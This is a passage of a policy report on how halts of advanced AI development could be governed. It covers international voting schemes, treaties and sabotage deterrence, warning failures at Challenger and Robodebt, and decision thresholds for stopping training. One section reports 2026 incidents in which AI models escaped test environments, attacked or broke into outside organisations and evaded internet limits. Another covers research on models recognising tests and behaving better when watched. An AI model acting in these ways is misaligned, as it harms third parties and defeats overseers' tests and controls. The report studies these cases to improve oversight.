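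In an AI race, officials might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper contrasts this with the Manhattan Project after Germany's defeat. Some of the project's scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of that at three in a million. The test went ahead because calculations put the chance below that limit.

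The three authors expect rivals to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Others would give allies a vote, or have the United States and China agree on limits before a race begins.

### Allies with votes

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, a consortium that countries founded in 1964 to run a shared network of communications satellites. The United States held most of the votes at first, but its partners gained a say in a technology it might have kept to itself. Forethought presents the plan as tentative work in progress.

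The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Voting power would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that respect the project's limits on training. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies could not vote.

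Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). A halt is not on the list of major decisions, so it would presumably need only a simple majority.

| Decision | Agreement needed | Could the US do it alone? | Could the US block it? | Could the other founders block it? |
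|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt or resume training | Over half the votes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deploy a model | Two-thirds of votes and six founders | No | Yes | Yes, if four refuse |
| Decrypt a model's weights | Six founders | No | No | Yes, if four refuse |

The United States could therefore order a halt against its partners' wishes, or refuse one that all of them wanted. The partners' strongest powers would be physical. Half the chips would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt each model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and divide them among the founders. Forethought includes these measures to keep the United States from seizing the project once it has built AGI, but a partner could also use a kill switch to stop an unsafe run.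 That would openly defy Washington, so partners would probably do it only in an extreme case.

It would be safer to settle this in the project's safety policy, which needs two-thirds of the votes to pass under the draft treaty. The policy could list the findings that would stop a run and require another two-thirds vote to resume it. The founders' separate consent would still matter, because if companies bought all of the 23% and the project counted only countries' votes, the American share would rise to about 68%, enough to pass a two-thirds vote alone. The main proposal includes the rule about founders' consent, but the draft treaty leaves it out.

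Forethought also expects pooled money, chips and talent to give the project a longer lead, and thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. To gain that lead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than developers would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive sooner in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. That is a bad trade if the partners then fail to agree on a pause, or if the larger runs produce a dangerous model before anyone sees a reason to pause.

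The United States might accept partners in the project because they can offer money and secure supplies of chips, and could threaten to withhold both. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the partners will have the most bargaining power before the project starts, so they would need to obtain their rights over a halt then.

### The Off Switch

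Giving allies a vote on a national AI project does not end the race it is part of. The MIRI team wants states to build an Off Switch instead, so that a halt can apply everywhere. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a switch with several levels, for different kinds of AI work and different lengths of halt. States would need to be able to respond to an emergency, such as a model that has copied itself out of its developer's computers, then pause for months or years, and finally maintain a moratorium for much longer. The US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states might hold the authority to use the switch. The team prefers collective control, which it thinks is less likely to serve an authoritarian government. It argues that a national project should pivot to a worldwide halt because racing prepares developers to solve only the easiest safety problems.

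*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty. In a shorter conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue for setting limits before the race rather than during it, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive inspections. By then more chips will have spread around the world, and states may have built secret data centres.

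The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A national AGI project would therefore break the treaty with its first large run, so nobody would have to decide in the middle of a race whether the evidence justified stopping. The limit is the drafters' best guess, and they set it low on purpose.

Smaller runs, down to 10²² operations, could begin only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. A new expert agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would monitor the run. It could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour and would decide when training could safely resume.

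An Executive Council would oversee this agency, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The council would act by consensus, and either member could veto the agency's decisions, so the United States could apparently lift a pause on an American run. In an emergency, the agency's director could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Under *Article III*, a related draft on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, all member states would instead elect the council. That would give smaller countries more say, but might make the two powers less willing to join.

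Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. The treaty would mean giving up some benefits of AI and the American lead, and a government could misuse the monitoring to control its own people. They think the current course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people might control the first superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that the two countries start with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They could then notify each other of major training runs and test ways to check compliance before they accept binding limits.

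### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic technology, which no other country had yet mastered, under international control. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, and license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs, dispose of those it had and share what it knew.

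Baruch insisted that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union was usually outvoted at the United Nations and regarded the veto as its main protection. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed keeping the veto and banning the bomb first, with every state destroying its stocks within three months.

Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Neither government stopped work during the talks. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, and the Soviet Union continued the bomb project that Stalin had accelerated in August 1945. The commission endorsed the American approach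 at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The MIRI draft avoids the dispute over the veto by giving one to both the United States and China. If either were suspected of cheating, it could block an inspection of its own sites or a ruling against it, since each decision requires consensus. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on the draft's "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI facilities. A state could take these actions without the council's prior approval, and the council would review them afterwards. If the United States or China had launched an attack, it could block a finding that the attack was wrong.

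The draft also reduces the problem of who goes first, since both countries would have to declare their large chip clusters within the same 120 days. But each could keep using the models it had already trained, so China might object that the treaty would preserve an American advantage. As long as Chinese models remain only months behind, this would be a smaller obstacle than the one in 1946, when only one side had the bomb.

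### Sabotage by rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armies want the abilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They also oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI, which they imagine as a compound in the American desert, full of chips and researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese citizens. Satellites would find it easily. China would have to assume that the United States would either gain lasting dominance or lose control of its AI, and either outcome would threaten China's survival. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would act before the project was finished.

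They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. A state that tried to dominate others with AI would expect them to disable its project, so it would not try. The attacks could escalate in steps:

1. Spies collect information from the project's staff and computers.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil a training run, for example by corrupting its data.
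3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that protecting a project from sabotage is impractical. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff.

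The historical evidence that rivals would act is mixed. Israel and the United States reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian equipment for enriching uranium, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. According to the paper itself, Bertrand Russell suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and both countries developed nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader would have even more reason to hesitate before attacking data centres in a country with thousands of nuclear weapons.

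War is the gravest risk of this approach. A government under attack may not know whether the attacker wants to stop one training run or is preparing a wider assault. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can reduce the danger by making clear in advance how they would respond to different projects, by building data centres far from cities, and by improving their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles. They add that sabotage is easier to hide because the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without software bugs. But secrecy weakens deterrence, because a government that blames a failed run on a software bug has not learned that its rival will stop it. A government may also blame its rival for a real bug and retaliate.

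Rivals are also poor judges of safety. They would attack because they feared the project's power, whether or not its safety case was sound, and they might leave a dangerous project alone if they thought it was weak. An attack that corrupted training data could even make a model less predictable. There is also no rule for when a project can restart, since rivals could attack again even after it had satisfied its own safety board.

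Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to be temporary. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards inspections and joint off switches, since a state that can show its data centres are harmless has less reason to fear an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly predicts that stable deterrence may come to resemble an Off Switch. Both camps also think agreements must be backed by force. They differ mainly on whether governments should negotiate limits first and keep force in reserve, or rely on the threat of force until they are ready to negotiate.

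### Speed, secrecy and China's place

The American government could stop an Intelsat-style project as quickly as it chose, but partners who wanted to stop it over American objections would need time to persuade each other. The MIRI draft gives a government accused of cheating five days to explain itself, which is fast for diplomacy. Speed matters less under the draft because its limits are meant to take effect well before a model becomes dangerous. Sabotage has to be much faster, because spies would have to discover a breakthrough, and their government would have to act on it, before the project gained a decisive advantage. If AI systems were doing most of the research, they might have only weeks.

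All three approaches depend on being able to see what others are building. Large data centres are hard to hide, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that intelligence agencies could probably find those with as few as about 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. The draft agreement would require states to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about two years to complete a training run of the banned size.

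Better algorithms make this harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a hidden cluster could achieve what had once taken 27 times as much computing. They propose restricting research into better training methods, though they admit that this is normally a bad idea. The restriction is also the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because a few people with ordinary computers might make an important discovery. They hope that interviews, intelligence and protection for whistleblowers would catch most violations, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A state that relied on sabotage would also struggle to find small projects, and it would have no right to inspect them.

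Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the United States would not accept Chinese membership. China could buy up to 23% of the shares, too few to block a major decision alone, and it would have no kill switch. If it stayed outside and respected the limits on training, it would still receive some profits and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Chinese leaders might doubt that an American-led project would keep that promise once it had superintelligence. They could then race or turn to sabotage, as they might against a purely American project. The best reply is that the allies would have their own reasons to hold the United States to its promises, and some power to do so, though this may reassure Japan or Germany more than China.

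### Other states in the invented case

In an Intelsat-style project, the American representative could postpone a scheduled training run without asking anyone, or let it go ahead even if every partner objected. If the safety policy required a pause whenever the project could not rule out deception by its AI, the partners could insist on the pause and help decide when it ended. Without such a rule, they would have to threaten to use the kill switches. This might get them a month's delay for more tests, but carrying out the threat on ambiguous evidence could end the partnership.

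The MIRI draft would have banned the run long before. If no treaty existed, the president could still pause the run and offer China a matching pause with inspections. Even if China agreed at once, declaring the chips could take the full 120 days the draft allows, about two-thirds of the six-month lead. The offer would be much easier to make if both countries had started tracking their chips and testing inspection methods years earlier.

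If the rival relied on sabotage, it might already have access to the project's computers. The monitoring team would then have to consider whether the current model's odd behaviour came from deception or from tampered training data. The project's leaders would also have a new reason to keep the team's warning secret, because a rival that learned of it might attack before the run began if it concluded that the United States was about to lose control.

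## Whether warnings reach someone who can stop the work

A president, a board, a committee of Congress or a foreign government can act on a warning only after hearing and believing it. Even a technician with the power to halt a training run has to notice the problem first. Experts had identified the problem before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight and in Australia's Robodebt scheme, but managers weakened their objections or kept them from the people in charge. In some of the AI incidents of 2026, the developers at first did not know what their own systems had done.

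### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joints, but cold made them stiffer and slower to move into place. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised its work.

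The forecast temperature for Challenger's launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past some of them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed what happened next from the testimony of those involved.

At 5.45 pm the day before the launch, Thiokol's engineers described their concerns to Marshall's managers by telephone. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood them to want a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they had only raised questions that needed looking into. He later confirmed that it was his decision not to tell Aldrich.

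In a second call at 8.45 pm, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April to meet it.

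Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching. When Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody answered.

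The burden of proof had been reversed during the evening. Contractors normally had to convince NASA that their equipment was ready to fly, but this time Marshall's managers asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his fears. He had been trying to get the data since October without success. Lund testified that his team "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that all the joints would fail, because all but one held the next morning. If managers require proof of failure before they will stop, they will reject almost any warning about a danger that is likely but not certain.

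At about 11.30 pm Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the area where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich and Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the director of the Kennedy Space Center and NASA's head of space flight. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known. Officials have good reason to say this after a disaster, but the commission also thought that the decision-makers would very probably have postponed the flight if they had known all the facts.

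After an earlier flight damaged a seal in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, which Mulloy then waived for six flights in a row. Aldrich, Thomas and the head of space flight knew nothing about the constraint or the waivers. The commission criticised Marshall's managers for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a less damning explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damaged seals as normal because each safe return made the damage look less alarming. If she is right, honest managers may also fail to pass on a warning because they no longer see it as one.

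### A separate engineering authority after Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers again had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

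The board recommended an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on all waivers. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived the constraint on his own boosters.

NASA created its technical authority under its chief engineer, but in 2006 it moved much of the work to the engineering departments of its field centres. Technical authorities still exist. They are funded separately from the projects they review and can appeal a disagreement as far as NASA's administrator. A project manager may proceed "at risk" while the appeal continues, so the system is better at getting objections to the top than at stopping work in the meantime.

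In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety told the administrator, Michael Griffin, that they opposed the next launch of the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off. Griffin launched it anyway, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, but that alone does not show that the risk was acceptable, since Challenger had also returned safely from nine flights before it was destroyed. Still, Griffin knew about his experts' objections and had to take responsibility for overruling them.

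### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to reclaim welfare payments it thought people should not have received. Benefits depended on how much a person earned each fortnight. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it equally among 26 fortnights, so somebody who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could seem to have hidden earnings. Anyone who could not show the figures were wrong received a demand for repayment.

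The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. In 2014 a Social Services lawyer advised that debts calculated by averaging might not comply with the law, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). A former Social Services director later described the department's legal advice as "black and white", SBS reported. Human Services also had its own evidence that averaging did not work. Its 2014 analysis showed that just over 95% of debts calculated this way differed from those staff had worked out by hand.

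The royal commission found no evidence that Social Services shared the written advice with Human Services at the time, according to LSJ, a legal magazine. But in January 2015 Social Services officials told Human Services that the plan would need new legislation. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, sent their comments to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then removed mentions of averaging and the need for legislation from the draft briefing for the minister.

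The final briefing mentioned legislation, but a reader would not easily have seen that averaging was the reason for it. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February 2015. The cabinet's budget committee approved the proposal it was sent in March, which did not mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed".

The royal commission concluded that Morrison had been warned and had done nothing to ensure that officials prepared the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that he had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Both findings can be true, because a minister can fail to follow up a warning without being corrupt. The other committee members had little chance to object because the document before them concealed the problem.

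By the end of 2016, people were complaining about inaccurate debts. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, began an inquiry. Social Services gave the Ombudsman the 2014 advice and new advice that supported the scheme. The royal commission found that the new advice was wrong, that its author had been under pressure, and that officials had falsely claimed the 2014 advice was about a different proposal. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, and it resumed.

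The royal commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. But it continued until November 2019, five years after the first legal advice and shortly after the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior lawyer, advised that averaging did not comply with the law.

By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly collected over A$750 million from 381,000 of them and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher number of victims, more than 500,000. The royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

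It also referred six people for further investigation. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission referred neither for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence.

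Several of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) aim to ensure that warnings reach senior decision-makers intact. The commission recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation accompany the proposal when it goes to ministers, and that officials finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. It also recommended that heads of departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

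A government AI project could adopt the first of these rules by attaching the monitoring team's full report, including any dissent, to every request to train or use a model. The director could add a reply but not rewrite the report. This would have prevented the redrafting in Robodebt, though a busy president might still read only the director's summary.

### Urgent messages

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed emergency channel is meant to get a warning to the top without such redrafting. It is modelled on CRITIC, the US system for urgent intelligence, which dates from 1959. In CRITIC's first year, the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified report Hastings-Woodhouse cites. The State Department now runs exercises with the goal of delivering a message in under ten minutes.

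According to the most detailed public description of the CRITIC system, from 1979, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could send it on. An automated system then delivered it to every recipient at once, giving it priority over less urgent traffic. For an AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse would let contractors write messages too, since they may do much of the work, and suggests that the NSA could deliver the messages to the president and the project's safety teams. Regular drills would prepare everyone to respond if the AI were found to have a dangerous ability.

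CRITIC delivers a message to several people at once, so no single manager can decide that the matter is closed. This is more useful than its speed, which would not have saved Challenger, because Reinartz could have telephoned Aldrich at any time that evening. For CRITIC to work this way, the NSA would have to send every message that met a simple written test, without judging whether the author was right. Otherwise an NSA official could block a warning just as Reinartz did.

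Staff would also need to use the channel rarely. If they used it for every odd test result, the president's aides would soon start sorting the messages, and a new layer of managers would decide which ones mattered. Staff could use the thresholds for reporting dangerous abilities to judge which findings justify an urgent message.

### Dissent panels

Many disputes on an AGI project would be slower and less clear than an emergency. An engineer might think that the project's tests are too easy, or that a safety case ignores an awkward result. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal channel for such disagreements, open to contractors as well as government employees.

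Some agencies' dissent channels only make sure leaders know about an objection. Others, usually those for technical disputes, must try to resolve it. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers this stronger kind, and her main example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Differing Professional Opinions process. A three-person panel reviews the objection. Its members should understand the subject and ideally come from outside the dissenter's chain of command. The dissenter can appeal if the panel does not adequately address the concern.

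In an AGI project, members of the internal audit team could sit on the panel, and a surrogate could present the case so that the dissenter stays anonymous. Anonymity matters because fear of punishment has often kept employees from using dissent channels. Agencies have occasionally punished people who used them, even though most prohibit retaliation, and whether whistleblower laws protect these people is untested. But anonymity may be hard to keep in a secret project, where perhaps five people have seen a particular test result.

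A panel would have been too slow on the night before Challenger's launch, but it could have reviewed the damaged seals the previous summer, when Thiokol's engineers were already worried. Similarly, a panel could settle an argument about the reliability of an AGI project's tests long before a training run depended on them. A panel would have helped less with Robodebt, where some officials who knew about the legal problem chose to hide it.

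### The AI incidents of 2026

OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and then attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI then deactivated and restricted access to an unreleased research model that had taken part.

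Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

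| Incident | Date of event | Detection or disclosure | Decision | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | OpenAI shut off the research model and later announced, on 18 August, a two-week pause in some training | The largest planned training run, also on hold, restarted on 28 August |
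| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused riskier kinds of training | The training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI agent evades internet limits | 20 September | OpenAI had reported it by 25 September | OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other work in which its most capable models use tools | Only once OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |

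OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to work out that its own models were probably responsible. In the invented case, only a week remains before the new run starts. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. OpenAI had plenty of evidence, but couldn't use it until someone looked at it and understood it.

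OpenAI reacted faster in September, when at most five days passed between the incident and the wider pause. The company may have improved its monitoring, or it may have been more alert after July. But the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the pause to incidents during the summer, in which case the delay was much longer. Anthropic's response is harder to time because its staff may have discovered the break-ins before the company disclosed them.

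Outsiders may notice a danger that a developer has missed, but only if it affects them. Hugging Face could detect an attack on its own computers, but it could not have detected a model that deceived OpenAI's testers and stayed on OpenAI's systems. If a government project had no connection to outside networks, it would be less likely to harm outsiders, but they would also be less likely to notice a problem and warn the project.

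Company staff can also warn the public. Nolan reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including several senior executives, signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to create ways to slow AI development. People on a classified project could not safely do the same, so the project would need better internal channels for warnings than a company does.

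### Models that recognise tests

Staff may also miss a danger because a model behaves well whenever its input looks like a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

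A model's ability to recognise a test matters most if it changes what the model does. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research examined this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information from users. In OpenAI's o3 model, the share of test runs with covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. When the researchers manipulated that reasoning, models behaved better if they thought they were being tested and worse if they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

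A good test result is weaker evidence if a deceptive model can recognise the test. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive, and its test catches 90% of deceptive models and never flags an honest one. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to about 2%. But suppose a deceptive model recognises the test half the time and then behaves well. The test then catches only 45% of deceptive models, and the chance of deception after a pass is still about 12%. The team sees the same result in both cases and may not know which figure applies.

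By early 2026 the problem was widely recognised. The International AI Safety Report, published that February by a panel of experts, said that models had more commonly begun to distinguish tests from real use. METR concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Going by that finding, they were treating the test as something to be solved, rather than hiding good or bad intentions from their testers.

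A bad result is still informative, because a model trying to look safe would have avoided it. The signs of deception in the invented case are therefore stronger evidence than a similar number of reassuring results would be. Project staff could also examine the model's internal workings and check how it behaves in its daily work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. Both methods are imperfect, so leaders should not treat the absence of warnings as evidence that a model is safe.

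### Which positions gain and which lose

Presidential control is weakest when the president depends on a single briefing from the project's director. Challenger's senior officials never heard from their engineers. Giving the monitoring team its own channel to the president and attaching its full report to every request for approval would fix much of this problem. Griffin's decision to launch Discovery suggests that a well-informed leader may still go ahead despite warnings, but that is a problem with the leader's judgement rather than the flow of information.

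The case for an expert board becomes stronger, mainly because the project's staff would have to show that a run was safe. That would prevent the reversed burden of proof that Lund described. But NASA also had formal reviews, and the certificates for Challenger's last flight did not mention the O-ring problem. A board that only read safety cases could be misled in the same way, so its right to question staff and inspect data may matter as much as its vote.

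The Challenger case also supports letting staff stop the work. The engineers had the relevant knowledge, and with that power they could have started a short pause without first convincing their managers. It is less clear that they would have used it. Boisjoly told the commission that he respected management's right to decide, and nobody on the call objected when Reinartz gave them the chance. Staff also cannot stop work over dangers they have not noticed, as in the first days after the Hugging Face attack.

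Outside checks work less well than their supporters might hope. The Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt helped the scheme continue because it relied on what the departments chose to hand over. Inspectors would need to see the original records and talk to staff themselves. Even then, a secret project would not have thousands of angry citizens keeping attention on it, as Robodebt did.

Foreign governments are the worst placed to learn about a problem inside a model. Spies might count a project's chips without finding out that its latest model gives testers strange answers. This weakens plans that rely on rivals or partners to intervene when a project becomes dangerous. It matters much less for the MIRI team's draft treaty, because the treaty's fixed limit on computing power applies whether or not anyone has noticed a danger.

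## How many people should be able to stop the work, and to restart it

People who receive the same warning may disagree about whether it justifies a halt. If any one of them can stop the work, the project will sometimes stop unnecessarily, but if all of them must agree to stop, it may continue into a disaster that most of them expected. The best rule depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

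### When stopping is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that a danger is real. Going on when it is real costs L, for example through losing control of a model. Stopping when it is not real costs C, mainly in lost time. The expected loss is p × L from going on and (1 − p) × C from stopping. Stopping is better when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

If continuing when the danger is real would do 99 times as much harm as stopping when it isn't, the project should stop whenever the danger has more than a 1% chance of being real. Most stops near that threshold would prove unnecessary but would still have been the right decision.

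Two officials can agree that p is 10% and disagree about whether to stop. One thinks L is 99 times C, which puts the threshold for stopping at 1%, and would stop. The other thinks a delay might lose the race and puts L at only five times C, which raises the threshold to about 17%, and would go on. More tests would settle their dispute only if p fell below 1% or rose above 17%.

The formula assumes that stopping removes the danger. If a halt would prevent the harm only half the time, perhaps because engineers might never find the fault, the threshold roughly doubles to 2%. The formula also treats stopping as a single choice with fixed consequences. An hour's pause is far less disruptive than a six-month halt, so it needs much weaker evidence, and engineers can use the hour to find out more. Nobody has reliable figures for p or L, so the formula is more useful for finding where people disagree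 than for settling the disagreement.

### One objector, a majority or everyone

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two extreme ways for organisations to combine the judgements of people who make mistakes. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one person approves it, while in a hierarchy everyone must approve. If people judge equally well in both, a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy does. A training run that any one reviewer can stop needs everyone's approval, so easy stopping corresponds to a hierarchy.

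*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees that require some number of approvals between one and all. Suppose three reviewers independently examine each training run. Each notices a real danger 60% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe run 10% of the time. The chance that all three miss a real danger is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so at least one notices it 93.6% of the time. The table also shows what would happen in 1,000 runs if 50 were dangerous.

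| Objections needed to stop | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped | Dangerous runs missed, of 50 | Safe runs stopped, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 93.6% | 27.1% | 3 | 257 |
| Two | 64.8% | 2.8% | 18 | 27 |
| Three | 21.6% | 0.1% | 39 | 1 |

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the best of these rules is to let any single reviewer stop a run. Its errors do about a third as much total harm as the majority rule's. If missing a danger is only five times as bad, the majority rule is best.

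*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah 1991) explains how to choose the number of approvals a project should need. Each possible vote count implies a probability that the project is good, and the best rule requires the fewest approvals at which going ahead is worthwhile. In the example, 5% of runs are dangerous. If nobody objects to a run, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 0.5%, below the 1% threshold for stopping. A single objection raises it to about 6%, enough to justify a stop.

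The number of objections needed to stop the project depends on the starting risk. If fewer than about 0.8% of runs were dangerous, one objection would not be enough. If more than about 10% were, the project should stop even when all three reviewers approve, because they miss too many dangerous runs for their approval to be reassuring. People who think AGI is very likely to be dangerous therefore have little reason to argue about voting rules until the tests improve.

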